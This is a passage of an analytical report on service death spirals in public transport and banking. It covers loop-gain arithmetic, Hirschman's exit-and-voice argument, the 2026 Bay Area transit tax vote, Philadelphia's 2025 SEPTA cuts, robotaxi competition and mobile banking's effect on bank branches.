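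A fare increase that drives riders away can also lead to a service cut. Holmgren (2007), in *Meta-analysis of public transport demand*, found that the common rule of thumb that ridership falls 0.3% for each 1% rise in fares holds only if researchers treat the amount of service as fixed.

A budget crisis can produce a high loop gain even when riders are not very sensitive to service cuts. An example on Pedestrian Observations describes a rail system that gets half of its operating costs from fares and can save only a quarter of those costs by cutting trains. With a frequency elasticity of 0.4, cutting service by 1% saves 0.25% of operating costs but loses fares worth 0.2% of them, so the loop gain is 0.8. To make up for losing 1% of its riders, the system would have to cut service by about 10%, and it would end up with 5% fewer riders.

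Redelmeier and El-Geneidy advise agencies to protect their most frequent routes, because going from 200 buses a day to 190 loses more riders than going from 100 to 90. That is true of the number of riders, but their equation assumes that a given percentage cut in service loses the same percentage of riders on every route. At three of the four agencies that Berrebi and colleagues studied, ridership responded most, in percentage terms, on the least frequent routes. If that is typical, the loop gain rises as service is cut, and a route that loses few riders in its first cuts may still have a tipping point at a lower frequency.

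## Political support when users leave

In the calculations so far, the city's payment to the bus agency stays the same while riders leave. But politicians set that payment, and the riders who leave are also voters. If those riders stop defending the service, the payment may shrink too, making the spiral stronger than fares and timetables alone would.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and complaining in order to improve it "voice". One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which was losing traffic to lorries even on journeys that suited trains, such as hauling peanuts some 800 miles from the north to the ports. Hirschman argued that the railway stayed bad despite this competition because the treasury covered its losses, so its managers had little to fear when customers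 left. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who cared most about good service, and they would have complained the loudest if they had been unable to leave.

When the price of a service rises, the people who value it least leave first, while a drop in quality first drives away the people who care most about quality, if they can afford something better. On this reasoning, a transit agency that keeps its fare at $2 and cuts its evening buses loses more of the riders who complain most effectively than one that raises the fare.

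Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway is his interpretation of a single case, and he did not measure who complained. The case also differs from a death spiral because the railway's money never ran out. A subsidy slows a spiral, but in Nigeria it also removed the managers' reason to win customers back.

### When the people who leave keep paying

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Public Provision of Private Goods and the Redistribution of Income* (1991). They consider a government that offers everyone schooling or medical care of decent but modest quality and pays for it with taxes. Richer people who want something better buy it privately but still pay the tax, so they help fund a service that only other people use. Besley and Coate show that this can move income from rich to poor even if everyone pays the same amount of tax.

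Hirschman's account and Besley and Coate's both describe users leaving a public service, but they differ in a way that a small example shows. Suppose a service has 100 users and a budget of $100,000, or $1,000 per user, and 20 users leave. Before they leave, $40,000 of the budget is fixed cost, and the other $60,000 pays for things that depend on the number of users, such as staff time.

| | Before | Budget holds | Money follows the user |
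|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Budget | $100,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Fixed cost | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Left to spend on each user | $600 | $750 | $500 |

When 20% of users leave a service with 40% fixed costs, the amount left to spend on each remaining user after fixed costs rises by a quarter if the budget holds, and falls by a sixth if the budget also shrinks by 20%. It stays the same if the budget falls by 12%, which is the 20% of users who left multiplied by the 60% of costs that vary with use. If 80% of costs were fixed, any budget cut larger than 4% would leave the remaining users worse off.

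When funding depends on the number of users, one round of departures can cause another. If ten more people leave because of the reduced service, spending on each remaining user drops to $429. Once 60 of the original 100 have gone, the fixed cost uses up the whole budget. Fares and per-pupil government funding for schools fall automatically as users leave.

The gain in the middle column also depends on the kind of service. A class that shrinks from 30 pupils to 24 leaves the teacher more time for each child. A bus that carries 32 people instead of 40 is less crowded but comes no more often. Besley and Coate's argument therefore fits schools, clinics and advice lines better than transport.

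### Evidence on opting out

Surveys give some support to the fear that people who opt out want to pay less. In *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* (2020), the political scientists Marius Busemeyer and Torben Iversen compared attitudes across rich countries and found that high earners support public spending less where private alternatives are more developed. Such comparisons cannot easily show which came first, because a country whose high earners never wanted generous public services would also end up with more private ones.

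Comparing individuals within a country raises a similar problem. Joan Costa-Font and Mireia Jofre-Bonet (2008), writing about private health insurance, call the possible loss of support a "secession of the wealthy". But a year's wait for an operation may lead a patient both to buy insurance and to lose faith in the public system, in which case the insurance did not change the patient's mind. Surveying the same people before and after they opt out gives better evidence, although the bad experience may still have come between the two interviews.

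The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998) that countries which aim benefits only at the poor end up redistributing less, because middle-class voters who receive nothing support smaller budgets. A human-run service used only by people who can't switch to an AI substitute resembles a benefit for the poor, even if the law entitles everyone to it.

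Later tests have produced conflicting results. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013), in *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited*, used newer data and found that the pattern no longer held. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël (2018), in *The Case for Welfare State Universalism*, used a different measure of how universal each country's system was and found that universal systems still redistribute more. Each comparison covers a few dozen countries at most, so the choice of measure can easily determine the result.

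### The Bay Area's transit deficits

The San Francisco Bay Area is a more direct test, because its voters had to decide in 2026 whether to pay for trains and buses that many of them had stopped using every day. Four agencies carry more than 80% of the region's transit riders: BART (regional trains), Muni (San Francisco's buses and trams), Caltrain (commuter trains down the Peninsula) and AC Transit (buses east of the bay). Their combined deficits exceeded $800 million a year, according to SPUR (2025), a regional planning and policy non-profit.

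BART lost riders mainly because of remote work. Its weekday ridership in the 2024 fiscal year was about 40% of its pre-pandemic level. BART reports that fares and parking fees covered nearly 70% of the cost of running its trains before the pandemic, and that fares now cover 25%. Nearly $2 billion in emergency aid kept the trains running, but BART expected to use it up by spring 2026 and then run deficits of $350 million to $400 million a year.

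BART could not close a gap of that size with service cuts. When it cut service by 40% during the pandemic, it saved only 12% of its operating costs, or 0.3% for each 1% of service cut. If riders react as in the earlier rail example, with 0.4% leaving for each 1% cut, BART's loop gain is about 0.33 with fares covering 25% of costs. When fares covered 70% of costs, it would have been 0.93. BART was therefore closer to a death spiral before the pandemic, when its finances looked healthy, than it is now. Its problem now is the size of its deficit, roughly $370 million. BART estimates that running 90% less service would close less than half of it.

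The agencies published lists of what they would cut without new money. *Voters Approve New Muni Tax* (Maxwell, 2026) compiles the lists, and *VOTERS SAY YES TO TRANSIT* (AC Transit) adds detail on AC Transit's buses.

| Agency | Threatened cuts |
|---|---|
| BART | Up to 15 stations, 70% of service hours and all evening trains |
| Muni | Up to 20 routes, all service after 9 pm and up to 2,100 jobs |
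| Caltrain | About a third of its stations and all weekend trains |
| AC Transit | Up to 16% of bus service, 100 buses and 300 jobs |

The cuts could have begun as early as January 2027, according to *Bumper to Bumper* (2026), a study by SPUR and the consulting firm Jacobs that projected their effects on the region. Rudick (2026), in *Two-Item Tuesday*, quotes the main results from a statement by the campaign for the new tax. The average evening commute over the Bay Bridge would take 75 minutes. Westbound morning delays at the Caldecott Tunnel, between Oakland and the suburbs to the east, would rise from 7 minutes to 27. About 430,000 people would no longer be able to walk or roll to a station, and riders who had to find another way to travel would spend an extra $3,280 a year.

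These numbers are probably pessimistic. They depend on the agencies' own lists of cuts, and a campaign chose which ones to publicise. Opponents of the tax argued that officials were exaggerating the cuts to pressure voters. The vote went against the outcome the study modelled, so nobody can check the projections against real traffic.

The traffic projections were aimed at drivers. People who drive across the Bay Bridge face less traffic when others take the train, so they have a reason to pay for trains they never ride. Hirschman made a similar point about schools. A family that moves its child to a private school still has to live among people the public schools taught. A service whose benefits go almost entirely to its users is in greater political danger, because people who leave lose little when it gets worse.

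### The vote of 3 November 2026

Five counties voted on Measure RTM, a 14-year sales tax of 0.5%, or 1% in San Francisco. It should raise about $980 million a year, according to *'The Bay Area has spoken'* (Russell, 2026). San Franciscans also voted on Proposition H, an annual tax on property that starts at $129 for a single-family home and should raise about $177 million a year for Muni.

Measure RTM and Proposition H both passed. Measure RTM, the regional tax, won 63.2% of the vote, or 1,360,302 votes to 792,374, in the counts of 23 to 25 November (Mautner, 2026, *How the Bay Area voted on Measure RTM*). It won a majority in all five counties, from 55.6% in Santa Clara to 79.2% in San Francisco. Proposition H had about 72.5% on election night. BART's general manager then said that the service cuts would not happen (Rasmus, 2026, *BART General Manager*).

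Both measures needed only a simple majority because citizens put them on the ballot by collecting signatures. In California, a tax for a special purpose needs two-thirds of the vote if a local government puts it on the ballot. Under that rule, the regional tax would have failed with 63% of the vote, and the agencies would have started making cuts.

The supporters were also well organised, unlike those of Hirschman's railway. Seamless Bay Area, a riders' advocacy group, says in *We saved public transit in the Bay Area!* (2026) that thousands of people and hundreds of organisations worked on the campaign. Maxwell reports that the regional campaign raised more than $7.5 million, with money from Salesforce, Meta and Genentech, and that San Francisco businesses including OpenAI and Anthropic gave more than $5 million to the campaign for Proposition H. Opponents spent little. Employers still wanted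 the trains to run even though their workers may have been riding less.

### Did support follow use?

The regional tax did best in the dense cities along the bay, where transit is most useful. It won 86.0% of the vote in Berkeley and 79.2% in Oakland. Fourteen of the 69 cities voted no, most of them outer suburbs or wealthy towns in the hills. Comparing neighbouring towns with and without a BART station is slightly fairer.

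| Area | With a BART station | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| East Contra Costa | Antioch 62.5% | Oakley 49.2%, Brentwood 46.2% |
| Tri-Valley and San Ramon | Dublin 55.4%, Pleasanton 50.3% | San Ramon 47.4%, Livermore 46.6% |
| Hills east of Oakland | Orinda 66.9%, Lafayette 62.2% | Moraga 60.1% |

In all three areas, the towns with a station were more supportive, though the gap was only 2 points between Lafayette and Moraga, compared with about 16 between Antioch and Brentwood. The towns also differ in other ways, including income and party loyalty, and people who like trains may choose to live near a station. Some results fit income or politics better than rail access. About 72% of voters in San Pablo and East Palo Alto, which have no BART or Caltrain station, supported the tax, compared with 53% in Fremont, which has BART. Mautner's map shows votes but not ridership, so it cannot separate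 these explanations.

Even so, regular riders alone could not have passed the tax. BART, Muni and AC Transit carry roughly 750,000 trips on a weekday. Most people make at least two trips, so that is probably fewer than 400,000 riders, some of them children or visitors who cannot vote. The tax got more than three times that many yes votes, so many of its supporters must ride only occasionally or not at all.

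San Francisco is the most interesting case for AI because robotaxis are common there. The city would also pay the higher rate, yet only one of its 509 precincts had a majority against the tax. If using a robotaxi quickly turned people against public transit, at least a few neighbourhoods should have shown some sign of it. TransForm, an advocacy group that supported the tax, had argued beforehand in *AC Transit, Muni, Caltrain Predict Service Collapse Without More Funding* that Waymos could not replace the missing service.

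The result is weak evidence about what happens later in a spiral. San Francisco is dense and strongly Democratic, and would probably have backed transit by a wide margin with or without robotaxis. Nobody has published figures on how robotaxi passengers voted. Remote work also caused most of the ridership loss behind the crisis, and BART reports that most of its riders have returned but travel less often. Those riders still have a reason to vote for transit.

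That last difference may matter a good deal for other services. A person who takes a robotaxi home at night and a bus to work in the morning has only partly left. A parent who moves a child to another school, or a client who gives up a human adviser altogether, has left completely, and Hirschman's argument applies more strongly to them. The Bay Area vote shows that a service can lose more than half of its trips and keep the support of a majority, but it is much weaker evidence about a service that has permanently lost more than half of its users.

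### Transit measures in other places

Most transit measures passed across the United States in 2026, not only in the Bay Area. Chinn (2026) reports in *Bay Area transit election wins reflect national support for transit funding* that voters approved 22 of 27 on 3 November, citing figures from the American Public Transportation Association, the industry's trade body. Haynes (2026) reports in *Transit Ballot Victories Signal Strong Voter Support* that they approved 56 of 66 over the whole year, worth more than $31 billion. The Bay Area accounts for about $14 billion of that, according to Planetizen's *Voters choose public transit, approve $31 billion in funding* (2026), so the number of measures approved is a better guide to national support than the total amount.

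Some of the victories came in places that are far from liberal. In *Transit Can Win at the Ballot Box, but You Have to Ask* (2026), the transit consultant Jarrett Walker lists Cobb County in Georgia, Macomb County in Michigan and Stark County in Ohio among them. He also points to Spokane, Washington, where voters renewed their transit agency's funding in a low-turnout August election. Seattle voters doubled an existing sales tax for transit. In most of these places only a small minority of people ride regularly, which again suggests that voters will pay for a service they seldom use.

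The 85% pass rate overstates how safe transit budgets are, because officials tend to hold a vote when they expect to win it. The tally leaves out cities like Des Moines and Louisville, where Walker's own firm recently redesigned the bus networks around large service cuts. Local and state leaders there had told the firm the cuts were unavoidable, and Walker wonders what would have happened if someone had asked the voters.

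The timing also helped. Petrol prices hit a record on election day, and nearly 90% of voters in an early exit poll were worried about them, according to Fitzgerald's *Midterm Results* (2026). Democrats also did well across the country that day. Both would make voters more supportive of public transit than usual, whatever they thought of their local agency. Spokane voted three months earlier, so these conditions had less effect on its result.

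Voters can also cut transit funding in votes that aren't about transit. Florida passed Amendment 3, which limits property taxes, local government's main source of money there. Walker expects emergency services to get the remaining money first and rural bus service to suffer badly. The transit agency for the St Petersburg area estimates that it may have to cut 25%, with deeper cuts in later years.

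## Public transport, ride-hailing and robotaxis

American buses were losing riders before the pandemic and before robotaxis were available to the public. Between 2012 and 2018, bus ridership fell by 15% and rail ridership by 3%, even though cities were adding people and jobs. Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues (2022), in *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?*, estimated how much each cause contributed and found that the largest was ride-hailing services with human drivers, such as Uber and Lyft.

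### Why buses lost riders before 2020

The National Academies' *Recent Decline in Public Transportation Ridership* (2022) estimates how ridership in each metropolitan area changed from year to year with fares, service, petrol prices and other factors. It then multiplies each estimated effect by the actual change in that factor between 2012 and 2018. The results cover 209 areas outside New York, grouped by how much each spends on transit. The results for buses are below.

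| Effect on bus ridership, 2012–2018 | Largest systems | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| More service | +2.6% | +4.9% | +4.0% |
| Fares | −0.3% | −0.3% | −4.0% |
| Population, jobs and density | +1.4% | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Cheaper petrol | −3.4% | −3.8% | −3.9% |
| Higher incomes, more cars, more home working | −1.7% | −1.8% | −1.5% |
| Ride-hailing | −10.2% | −11.8% | −9.8% |
| Shared bikes and electric scooters | −2.7% | −2.1% | −0.8% |
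| Unexplained | +0.1% | −2.4% | +0.4% |
| Actual change | −14.4% | −15.8% | −14.6% |

Ride-hailing did not measurably reduce rail ridership in the biggest metropolitan areas, perhaps because trains avoid traffic and long car rides are expensive, but it reduced rail ridership in medium-sized areas by about 10%.

The ride-hailing row is less certain than it looks, because the model counts the years since ride-hailing reached each area. Its estimate would therefore include the effect of any other problem that began at about the same time and grew steadily. The researchers also tried more than 100 versions of the model before settling on this one. In its favour, ride-hailing reached different areas in different years, and the model accounts for nearly all of the bus decline in two of the three groups. It did worse for rail, missing 4 to 5 percentage points of the decline.

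Whatever the exact share, this was mostly a steady decline, not a death spiral. As riders left, the agencies increased the miles their buses ran by 4% in the largest areas, 12% in the medium ones and 9% in the small ones. Total fare revenue fell, so public money must have covered the difference. Premise 3, that the provider raises prices or cuts quality, was therefore false for most of these agencies.

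Small agencies are a possible exception. Their average fare rose by 18% after inflation, and they lost about 4% of their bus riders as a result. It is unclear whether they raised fares because riders had left. The average is fare income divided by trips, so it would also rise if riders with discounts left first.

In the same model, a 1% change in bus service changed ridership by 0.45%, so an agency that cut service in proportion to its losses would have a loop gain of 0.45. That is between the Miami and Montreal figures and well below 1. It is probably the best of the three estimates for a typical American city because it is based on many places over time, although riders may respond more strongly over several years.

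### The pandemic and remote work

Before the pandemic, transit lost 0.76% of its riders for each additional percentage point of employees working from home, according to the National Academies. At that rate, a ten-point rise would cut ridership by about 8%. BART's weekday ridership in the 2024 fiscal year was still only about 40% of its pre-pandemic level. The 0.76% figure clearly can't be used to predict ridership on a railway that carried office workers downtown, since they were the people most able to work from home.

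Riders have been returning to public transport in the US. Americans made 2.05 billion transit trips in the third quarter of 2025, 6.7% more than a year earlier, according to APTA's *Public Transportation Ridership Report* (2025). WHYY's *SEPTA’s year in review* (2025) reports that Philadelphia's ridership had recovered to about 80% of its pre-pandemic level by the end of that year.

Service cuts may be holding back part of the recovery in ridership. The Paoli/Thorndale rail line west of Philadelphia carried more than 6 million passengers in 2019 and has not returned to that level. Inside Climate News' *Without Well-Funded Public Transit, Philadelphia’s Climate Future Looks Bleak* attributes this partly to remote work and partly to a timetable that still has fewer trains than in 2019. If so, remote work caused the first loss of riders and the reduced timetable is prolonging it, which is a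 mild version of the loop. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What ride-hailing did to transit

Ride-hailing is the nearest precedent for robotaxis because both offer passengers a private car on demand, but it isn't an AI substitute because a person drives. 48 Hills' *Uber and Lyft are undermining public transit, a new study shows* quotes Uber's stock market filing, which listed public transportation among the things the company hoped to replace.

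The best-known study, Hall, Palsson and Price's *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (2018), found that Uber increased transit ridership. It used differences in when Uber arrived in American cities and how widely it caught on. Two years after Uber arrived, the average agency had 5% more riders than it would otherwise have had. The gain was greater in larger cities and for smaller agencies. An agency with few routes in a big city leaves many gaps in service, and a cheap ride can take someone to the station or home after the last bus.

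Later studies mostly found that public transport lost riders. Graehler and co-authors analysed 22 cities and estimated losses of 1.7% of bus riders and 1.3% of rail riders for each year after ride-hailing arrived, as reported by Streetsblog San Francisco (2019). According to the same article, daily Uber and Lyft trips in New York rose from 60,000 to 600,000 between 2015 and 2018, while daily transit boardings fell by 580,000. The similar size of the two changes is probably a coincidence, since some of those rides must have replaced taxis and private cars.

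Grant and Sturgeon (2024), in *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?*, studied hourly BART ridership between 1,892 pairs of stations from 2009 to 2018. Rain and cold had always put some people off the train, and bad weather put off more of them once Uber was available, as would be expected if ride-hailing was drawing riders away. Faster road traffic also reduced ridership by more than it had before. Grant and Sturgeon estimate that ride-hailing reduced BART's ridership by about 10% over the whole period.

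Ridership fell modestly during commuting hours but sharply at night and on trips to and from the airport. The drop at night could feed a death spiral, because late trains are often the emptiest and an agency short of money tends to cut them first. Some people still need those trains, including night-shift workers who can't afford a ride home.

The studies disagree partly because of price and timing. Grant and Sturgeon describe work by Nelson and Sadowsky (2018), who found that Uber complemented transit when it arrived but began to replace it once Lyft entered the same city. They attribute the change to competition between the two companies, which pushed fares down. Hall and colleagues measured the first two years, when rides were scarcer, whereas the National Academies data run to 2018 and show losses that build up over time. Robotaxis could follow the same course if they start out expensive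 and get cheaper, so an early finding that they help transit would be weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

The effect also varies by city. Hall and colleagues found gains in populous cities but losses in cities where many people already rode transit, and San Francisco fits both descriptions. Individual systems can also differ from the national estimate of almost no effect on rail in the largest areas. BART, for example, lost a tenth of its riders. It may be unusually exposed because it serves an airport and runs long distances through suburbs with few late trains.

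### What passengers say they would have done

*Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also collects the results of surveys that asked ride-hailing passengers how they would otherwise have travelled. In San Francisco, 33% of ride-hailing trips replaced transit. In Denver, 22% replaced transit and only 1% connected with it. In Santiago, Chile, the figures were 38% and 3%.

A larger University of California, Davis, survey of about 9,600 people in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego found that more than half of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or would not otherwise have happened. Transit was the option people gave up most often, and people without a car were more likely than others to give it up. This weakens the assumption that riders who seem captive will always stay on transit, because some will pay for a ride when the bus is bad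 enough.

These percentages are shares of ride-hailing trips, so the share of transit trips lost also depends on the size of ride-hailing. If ride-hailing had replaced transit in New York as often as San Francisco riders said it did, the 540,000 extra daily rides would have removed about 180,000 transit trips, or somewhat more after counting shared cars and transfers. That is a serious loss, but well under the 580,000 boardings that transit lost.

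Jin and colleagues used a route planner to find the best transit alternative to each of 16.9 million ride-hailing trips taken in Shanghai in September 2022. About 9% of the trips had an alternative with a short walk and a journey at most 15 minutes longer, and another 9% took someone to or from a station. Another team had found, using 2016 data, that 15 to 38% of Shanghai's ride-hailing trips competed with transit. Jin and colleagues think the relationship has changed as the metro has grown and the ride-hailing market has matured.

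They may be right, but their figure ranges from 5% to 22% depending on how close the alternative has to be, so part of the change could come from the method. Passengers who had a close alternative also might not have used it. Chicago's ride-hailing trips in 2019 and 2020 seemed to compete with transit much more, since 45 to 50% had a transit equivalent and only 2% connected with transit.

### Philadelphia's cuts of 2025

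SEPTA, which runs Philadelphia's buses, trolleys, metro and regional trains, made the kind of sudden, deep cut that a death spiral requires. It did so because it had a recurring deficit of $213 million that Pennsylvania's legislature had not agreed to cover, not because it was losing riders. Ridership had grown year on year for 51 months in a row, according to SEPTA's *Ridership* (2025).

On 24 August 2025 SEPTA eliminated 32 bus routes, shortened another 16 and ran fewer buses, trolleys and metro trains on the rest, cutting service by 20% overall. It planned to cut regional trains by a fifth in September. In January it would have closed five rail lines and stopped metro and regional trains at 9 pm.

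In the week before Labor Day, ridership on the buses and metro was 17% below SEPTA's forecast. In the first five days, drivers left more than 4,000 people at stops because their vehicles were full, and 26% more bus trips ran late, according to WHYY's *Full SEPTA service to be restored Sept. 14* (2025). One student said her daily travel costs had risen from about $5 on the bus and train to $60 in ride-share cars (Hendrickson, *Temple students face steep commuting costs after SEPTA service cuts*, 2025).

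A 17% fall in ridership after a 20% service cut implies a frequency elasticity of about 0.85, nearly twice the national estimate. The 0.85 figure is rough because it covers a single week in late August, when passengers were confused, and relies on a forecast instead of a control group. It may still be closer to what happens when an agency removes whole routes, because the national estimate comes mostly from small adjustments.

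SEPTA's cuts lasted three weeks. The city redirected some of its subsidy to restore routes that schoolchildren used, and on 4 September a judge ordered SEPTA to reverse all the cuts. The next day the agency asked the state to let it run the service with up to $394 million of its money for repairs and new vehicles. SEPTA's general manager, Scott Sauer, said the order had not directly caused the reversal, and called the plan "a Band-Aid". Full service returned on 14 September, when the base fare also rose from $2.50 to $2.90, part of a 21.5% fare increase, according to Metro Philadelphia's *More service, higher prices for riders as SEPTA undoes cuts*. Sauer expected the increase to raise about $31 million a year, a seventh of the deficit.

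Passengers came back over the following months, according to SEPTA's monthly reports, including those for September, October and May (*Ridership*, 2026).

| Month | All ridership, change on a year earlier | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (cuts in the last week) | −2% | −1% |
| September 2025 (service restored on the 14th) | −4% | −6% |
| October 2025 | −3% | −3% |
| May 2026 | 0% | +2.8% |
| July 2026 | +1.7% | +3.5% |

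In the bus-line model, a temporary loss can push a line past a tipping point from which it doesn't recover. That did not happen in Philadelphia, probably because three weeks is too short for most people to buy a car or change jobs. The recovery is less complete than it looks. Ridership had grown by 7% in the year to May 2025 and then stopped growing, so SEPTA seems to have lost about a year's growth. The higher fare alone could explain that, since a 16% rise in the base fare would reduce bus ridership by about 9% at the national fare elasticity of 0.57 for buses. World Cup and baseball crowds also raised July's figures.

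Premise 5 failed in Philadelphia because public money filled the gap, but that money came out of future maintenance. SEPTA had recently inspected and repaired 223 decades-old rail cars out of necessity, and postponing other work could bring back the breakdowns and delays that drive passengers away. The stopgap expires in July 2027, and Pennsylvania's 2026–27 budget again included no new money for transit, according to WHYY's *SEPTA funding uncertainty looms after Pennsylvania budget approval* (2026). The rating agency Moody's nevertheless raised SEPTA's outlook from negative to stable in September 2026, while still warning about state funding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *SEPTA had ‘better-than-expected financial performance’ this year* (2026).

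### Robotaxis in California

California has the best robotaxi data, because Waymo has to report its trips to the state regulator. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* counts 13.8 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025, growing by an average of 15% a month. The journalist John Lorinc cites regulator figures showing a rise from 25,000 trips a week in 2024 to almost 300,000 in March 2026. By then, Waymo had about 10% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco and about 5% in Los Angeles County.

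Growth now seems much slower. If the March count and Hubbard's September figure of 357,000 a week are comparable, trips grew by about 3% a month in between.

Waymos also drive a lot without passengers. Only 54% of their miles in California had a passenger, and since mid-2025 the share has levelled off at 55 to 57%. A report described in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* found that Waymos drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. At those rates, Waymos would drive about 15% more than Uber and Lyft cars to carry the same passengers. Waymo says that its empty miles are falling as the fleet becomes more efficient, and that its roughly 3,500 cars are a tiny part of the traffic.

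Extra traffic slows buses that share the road, which starts the congestion loop Pandey and Lehe described for streetcars. San Francisco has let Waymo and Uber serve passengers on Market Street, one of its main bus corridors, since August 2025. The city presented this as a complement to Muni.

In February 2026, 5% of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Four in ten of those who had ridden in one said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must be because confident people try driverless cars first, but if riding in one also makes people more comfortable, the share who are uncomfortable could shrink quickly.

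Los Angeles County looks similar to the country as a whole, even though Waymo operates there. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft. Robotaxi users were younger and more likely to have a degree, even among people with similar incomes.

In the same survey, about 23% of residents thought driverless cars were safe from harassment and crime, compared with 12% for the bus and 6% for Metro trains. The order reversed for accidents, with 9% considering driverless cars safe, 19% the bus and 23% Metro trains. Women in particular rated driverless cars as safer from harassment than cars with a stranger driving. People who worry most about harassment on the train may be the first to switch to robotaxis, and a transit agency can't win them back by improving its timetable.

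### Have robotaxis cost transit any riders yet?

Bay Area transit ridership has grown while robotaxis have spread. BART carried nearly 200,000 riders on an average weekday in October 2025, 10.7% more than a year before, according to its *October saw highest average weekday ridership since the pandemic* (2025). Growth then accelerated, and *A Bay Area Public Transit Renaissance is Underway* (Griffiths, 2026) cites national figures that show BART, Caltrain and two other agencies growing by more than 15% in a year. Griffiths was campaigning for the new transit tax at the time, but the figures come from APTA. BART has said ridership would still need to more than double to close its deficit from fares alone.

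Transit ridership has been flatter in Los Angeles, the other large robotaxi market in California. Metro's boardings in September 2025 were 1.9% lower than a year earlier, after a 6% fall in June that LA Metro's *New A Line Extension Service, Rise in Leisure Travel* (2025) links to federal law enforcement activity. Robotaxis are unlikely to have caused the June fall, because Waymo suspended its service there that month during the unrest.

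Ridership growth like BART's does not prove that robotaxis are harmless to public transport. Office workers were returning, trains were running more often in the evenings, and Caltrain had new electric trains. These changes could easily have masked a loss of riders to robotaxis.

Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California come to about 51,000 a day. If all of them were in the Bay Area, each carried 1.4 people (the Waymo average), and a third replaced transit, as San Francisco's ride-hailing passengers reported, transit would lose about 24,000 trips a day, or 3% of the 750,000 that BART, Muni and AC Transit carry on a weekday. The true figure must be lower because many of the rides are in Los Angeles, and lower still if most passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, since transit had already lost those people. An effect of 1 or 2% would be almost impossible to see in ridership growing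 by more than 10% a year.

By the same arithmetic, robotaxis would have to provide about 1.7 million rides a week in the Bay Area for transit there to lose 15% of its riders, as in Miller's scenario. That is nearly five times the number Waymo now provides in the whole state. Reaching it would take less than a year if rides grew 15% a month, and more than four years if they grew 3% a month.

A proper causal estimate would compare cities that robotaxis reached at different times, as Hall and colleagues did for Uber. It would need several years of data from each city, because public transport's losses to ride-hailing took time to build, and it would have to separate robotaxi rides that replace an Uber from those that replace a bus. China's ride-hailing data give some idea of what to expect in cities with excellent metros, but the cars in the Shanghai records had human drivers.

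### The price at which a robotaxi rivals the bus

Waymo's fares are currently higher than Uber's. State of This City's blog post *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) puts the difference at 10 to 27%, which is weak evidence but plausible for a service with more demand than its cars can meet. For a death spiral in public transport, the comparison with the bus matters more.

Bus fares are usually the same for any distance, while robotaxis charge largely by distance. Waymo's reported trips and miles imply an average passenger ride of about 3.4 miles. To match Philadelphia's $2.90 bus fare, a robotaxi would have to charge about $0.85 a mile on a ride of that length and $0.29 a mile on a ten-mile ride. Two people travelling together pay two bus fares, so a robotaxi could match the bus on the 3.4-mile ride at $1.71 a mile.

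Most people would also pay something to save time. The price at which a rider is indifferent between the two is

price per mile = (bus fare + value of the time saved) / miles

This table applies the formula to the 3.4-mile trip for one person.

| Time the robotaxi saves | Rider values an hour at $10 | Rider values an hour at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| 15 minutes | $1.59 | $2.32 |
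| 30 minutes | $2.32 | $3.79 |

Grant and Sturgeon cite an estimate that ride-hailing cost between $0.65 and $2.00 a mile in 2016, depending on place and time of day. Because Waymo charges a premium and prices have risen for a decade, a robotaxi today probably costs more than $2 a mile in most places. It already competes with the bus for a well-paid person who saves half an hour and for a couple who save 15 minutes, but it is far from competitive for someone on a low income whose bus comes every few minutes. Rail is even less likely to lose riders on long trips. In 2017 the ride from downtown San Francisco to the airport cost $8.95 on BART and about $30 by Uber.

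A robotaxi company would find it hard to reach $0.85 a mile while its cars drive so far empty. At 0.71 empty miles for each paid one, it would have to cover the car, its sensors, electricity, cleaning and remote staff for about $0.50 per mile driven. Robotaxis may therefore take years to become cheaper than the bus. Competing on price and time together would need a much smaller price cut, perhaps to $1.50 a mile. At that price, a rider who values an hour at $10 and saves 15 minutes would start to switch.

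A transit agency that cuts service also raises the price at which riders would switch to a robotaxi. If fewer buses add ten minutes to the trip, that price rises by about $0.50 a mile for the same rider, so the robotaxi company gains passengers without lowering its fare.

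## Bank branches and mobile banking

The shift from bank branches to mobile banking is the clearest measured case of one group's switch to a substitute harming another group. Branches are private and receive no subsidy, and smartphones rather than AI drew their customers away. But mobile banking has had longer to take effect than robotaxis, which have so far attracted too few passengers to show what happens to the people who still ride the bus.

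In 2013, 5.5% of American households with a bank account mainly used a phone to manage it. By 2023 more than 48% did, according to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) survey reported in ABA Banking Journal (2024). In the FDIC's 2019 survey, 58% of people under 45 mainly banked by phone, but only 21% of those over 45 did. Premise 1, that some users move to the substitute, clearly holds, and adoption has remained partial for years.

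### The arrival of 3G

*Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) used the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for full banking on a phone, to isolate the effect of mobile banking. All the estimates below come from an earlier draft (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022), which sets out the method in detail, and the journal version may have revised them.

3G coverage reached American counties at different times, rising from about 4% in 2007 to 86% in 2018. The draft compares counties within the same state and year, and each county with its own past, so a nationwide shock such as the financial crisis cannot produce the result alone. Full 3G coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4%. By this estimate, 3G explains about a sixth of the 9% total decline in branches over the period. Counties with younger populations lost about twice the share of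 their branches that older counties did.

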